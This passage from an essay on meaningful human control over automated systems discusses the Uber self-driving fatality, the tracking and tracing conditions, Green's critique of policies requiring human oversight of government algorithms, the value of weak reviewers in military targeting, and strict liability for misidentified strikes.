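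NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television programme was playing on another phone. They also blamed Uber for sending her out alone, and one of them said a crash had been bound to happen.

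Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She had a brake, a steering wheel and enough time to use them, so she had far more control than Elish's definition suggests, and if she was watching television, she was clearly at fault. But an employer that leaves thousands of hours of monotonous watching to people working alone should expect some of them to stop watching. The prosecution treated blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, though her fault did not reduce Uber's, and most of the decisions the NTSB criticised never came before a jury.

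The officer who approved the clinic would be a clearer example if the commander had allowed only 20 seconds. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job as Uber described it, but an officer given 20 seconds could not have done the job properly.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that its results can always be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that the human or institution to which the results are traced must understand the system.

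We can apply the first condition by asking whether the outcome would change if a fact that ought to matter were different. If the third item in the file had been a photograph of patients queuing outside the building, the approval would have been the same, because the officer opened only the first item. The approval therefore does not track the presence of patients. The whole system might still track it if the software compared each target with a list of clinics, but the officer would add nothing to that tracking.

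Tracing requires finding someone who understood the risk, which is harder than finding the officer named in the log. This officer does not know how often the software is wrong or how old its records are, so an investigator would have to look further up the chain of command, perhaps to the commander who heard that a tenth of the list was wrong. If nobody there understood the risk either, the tracing condition fails, even if there are signatures on file.

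A token approval therefore fails the tracking condition and only appears to satisfy the tracing one. The frigate's automatic gun can satisfy both without any approval. If the captain knows the gun's error rate and has limited where, when and at what it may fire, its behaviour responds to the captain's reasons and the result traces back to someone who understood the gun.

The conditions are still too easy to meet in one respect, because "at least one human" could be a junior engineer who understood the danger but had no power to stop the sale. Anyone who uses tracing to assign blame should also ask what that person could have done.

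### Justifying the check as well as the machine

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government software. He argues that these policies have two flaws: most research suggests that people cannot oversee the software reliably, and the assumption that they can makes faulty software look safe to adopt and shifts the blame from those who chose it to the staff who use it.

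One of his examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the program blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had also admitted that the program was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

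Another example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, so the court in effect approved the program on the condition that it not change sentences. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never do so.

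Green wants institutions to justify the software before anyone uses it. An agency would first explain in writing why the software suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Researchers would test this oversight with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the software without approval. It would then have to keep monitoring how staff use the software. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's consent.

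Green would base the amount of automation on how trustworthy the software is and how much the decision needs individual judgement. Trustworthy software could largely take over decisions that need little judgement. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the software is poor, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless tests show that the software helps them. By this standard, intercepting ballistic missiles is a good candidate for automation, and choosing which houses to bomb is a bad one.

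Green slightly overstates the first flaw he identifies. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the program's errors. Some people can oversee some systems, which is a good reason to demand evidence about the particular staff and software. But the second flaw would remain even if oversight worked perfectly, because a good reviewer can make an unjust program run more smoothly.

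Green's proposal is about civilian agencies, and armed forces could not publish their targeting thresholds without helping the enemy. A committee of legislators with security clearance could instead examine the thresholds and the results of seeded error tests. This would be less democratic than Green's version, but senior people would be on record as having decided to trust the review.

### What a weak check is worth

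Some reviewers who catch very few errors are still worth keeping, although Green's argument might suggest removing them. Suppose software recommends 1,000 buildings, 100 of them wrongly, and a hurried reviewer catches only 5% of the errors and rejects 1% of the correct targets. The reviewer spares five wrong buildings and sends nine lawful targets back for another look. If each wrong strike would have killed 12 people, as at the clinic, the reviewer has saved 60 lives and done little harm. The same error rates would do much more harm in missile defence, where nine wrongly rejected targets are nine missiles that get through.

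A named person also has a duty that software cannot have. The officer can refuse an order, testify about it or talk to a journalist. The public learned what it knows about Lavender largely from officers who were present. It is less certain whether the duty makes people more careful. In an experiment involving a drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. People who are there only to sign may not feel the duty is theirs.

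Requiring a person to approve each attack could also limit how many an armed force can make, but only if the approval takes time. If each approval took 20 seconds, 40 officers working 12 hours could approve 86,400 targets a day, far more than any air force could bomb. If each had to take at least 15 minutes, they could approve at most 1,920.

A weak check is dangerous when others rely on it. If the hurried reviewer's commander accepts a lower threshold because "a person looks at everything", and the wrong entries rise from 100 to 110, about 105 get through, compared with 100 under the old threshold with no reviewer. A headquarters should therefore set its thresholds as though it had no reviewer, and treat anything the reviewer catches as a bonus.

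### Open automation and strict liability

An organisation that knows its reviewers add nothing could openly declare the decision automatic. Responsibility would then clearly fall on whoever chose to automate, as in air defence, but the people harmed would still get no compensation. Strict liability would compensate them, because whoever runs the system must pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody proves that anyone was careless.

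The two work well together. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, each of whom loses €400. A serious review would cost €150,000 and correct 600 of the refusals. If the bank has to pay only when it was careless, and a quick click by an employee counts as care, it pays nothing and has no financial reason to buy the review. Under strict liability, the bank gains nothing from a token reviewer. It pays €400,000 without the serious review, or €310,000 with it, including the cost of the reviewers. If the review would correct only 300 refusals, the total with it is €430,000, so the bank does better to automate openly and compensate everyone.

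States have accepted strict liability for dangerous machines before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada relied on the treaty in its claim, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

A similar rule could make states pay whenever they attack a building or vehicle that they have misidentified. The families of the people in the clinic would not have to prove who opened which item in the file. The rule should apply to states and not to individual officers, because punishing a person who was not at fault would be unjust. It should also cover misidentifications by people working without software, because otherwise a state could avoid paying by adding a person's signature to the software's decision.

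Armed forces are less sensitive to cost than banks, and a state might find it cheaper to pay for deaths than to prevent them, especially if it values foreign lives at a few thousand dollars each. It could also deny carrying out the strike. Compensation also doesn't replace a criminal trial for a commander who knew that the list was full of homes. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. A state that paid the families of the 12 dead without publishing its investigators' findings would still owe them that information.
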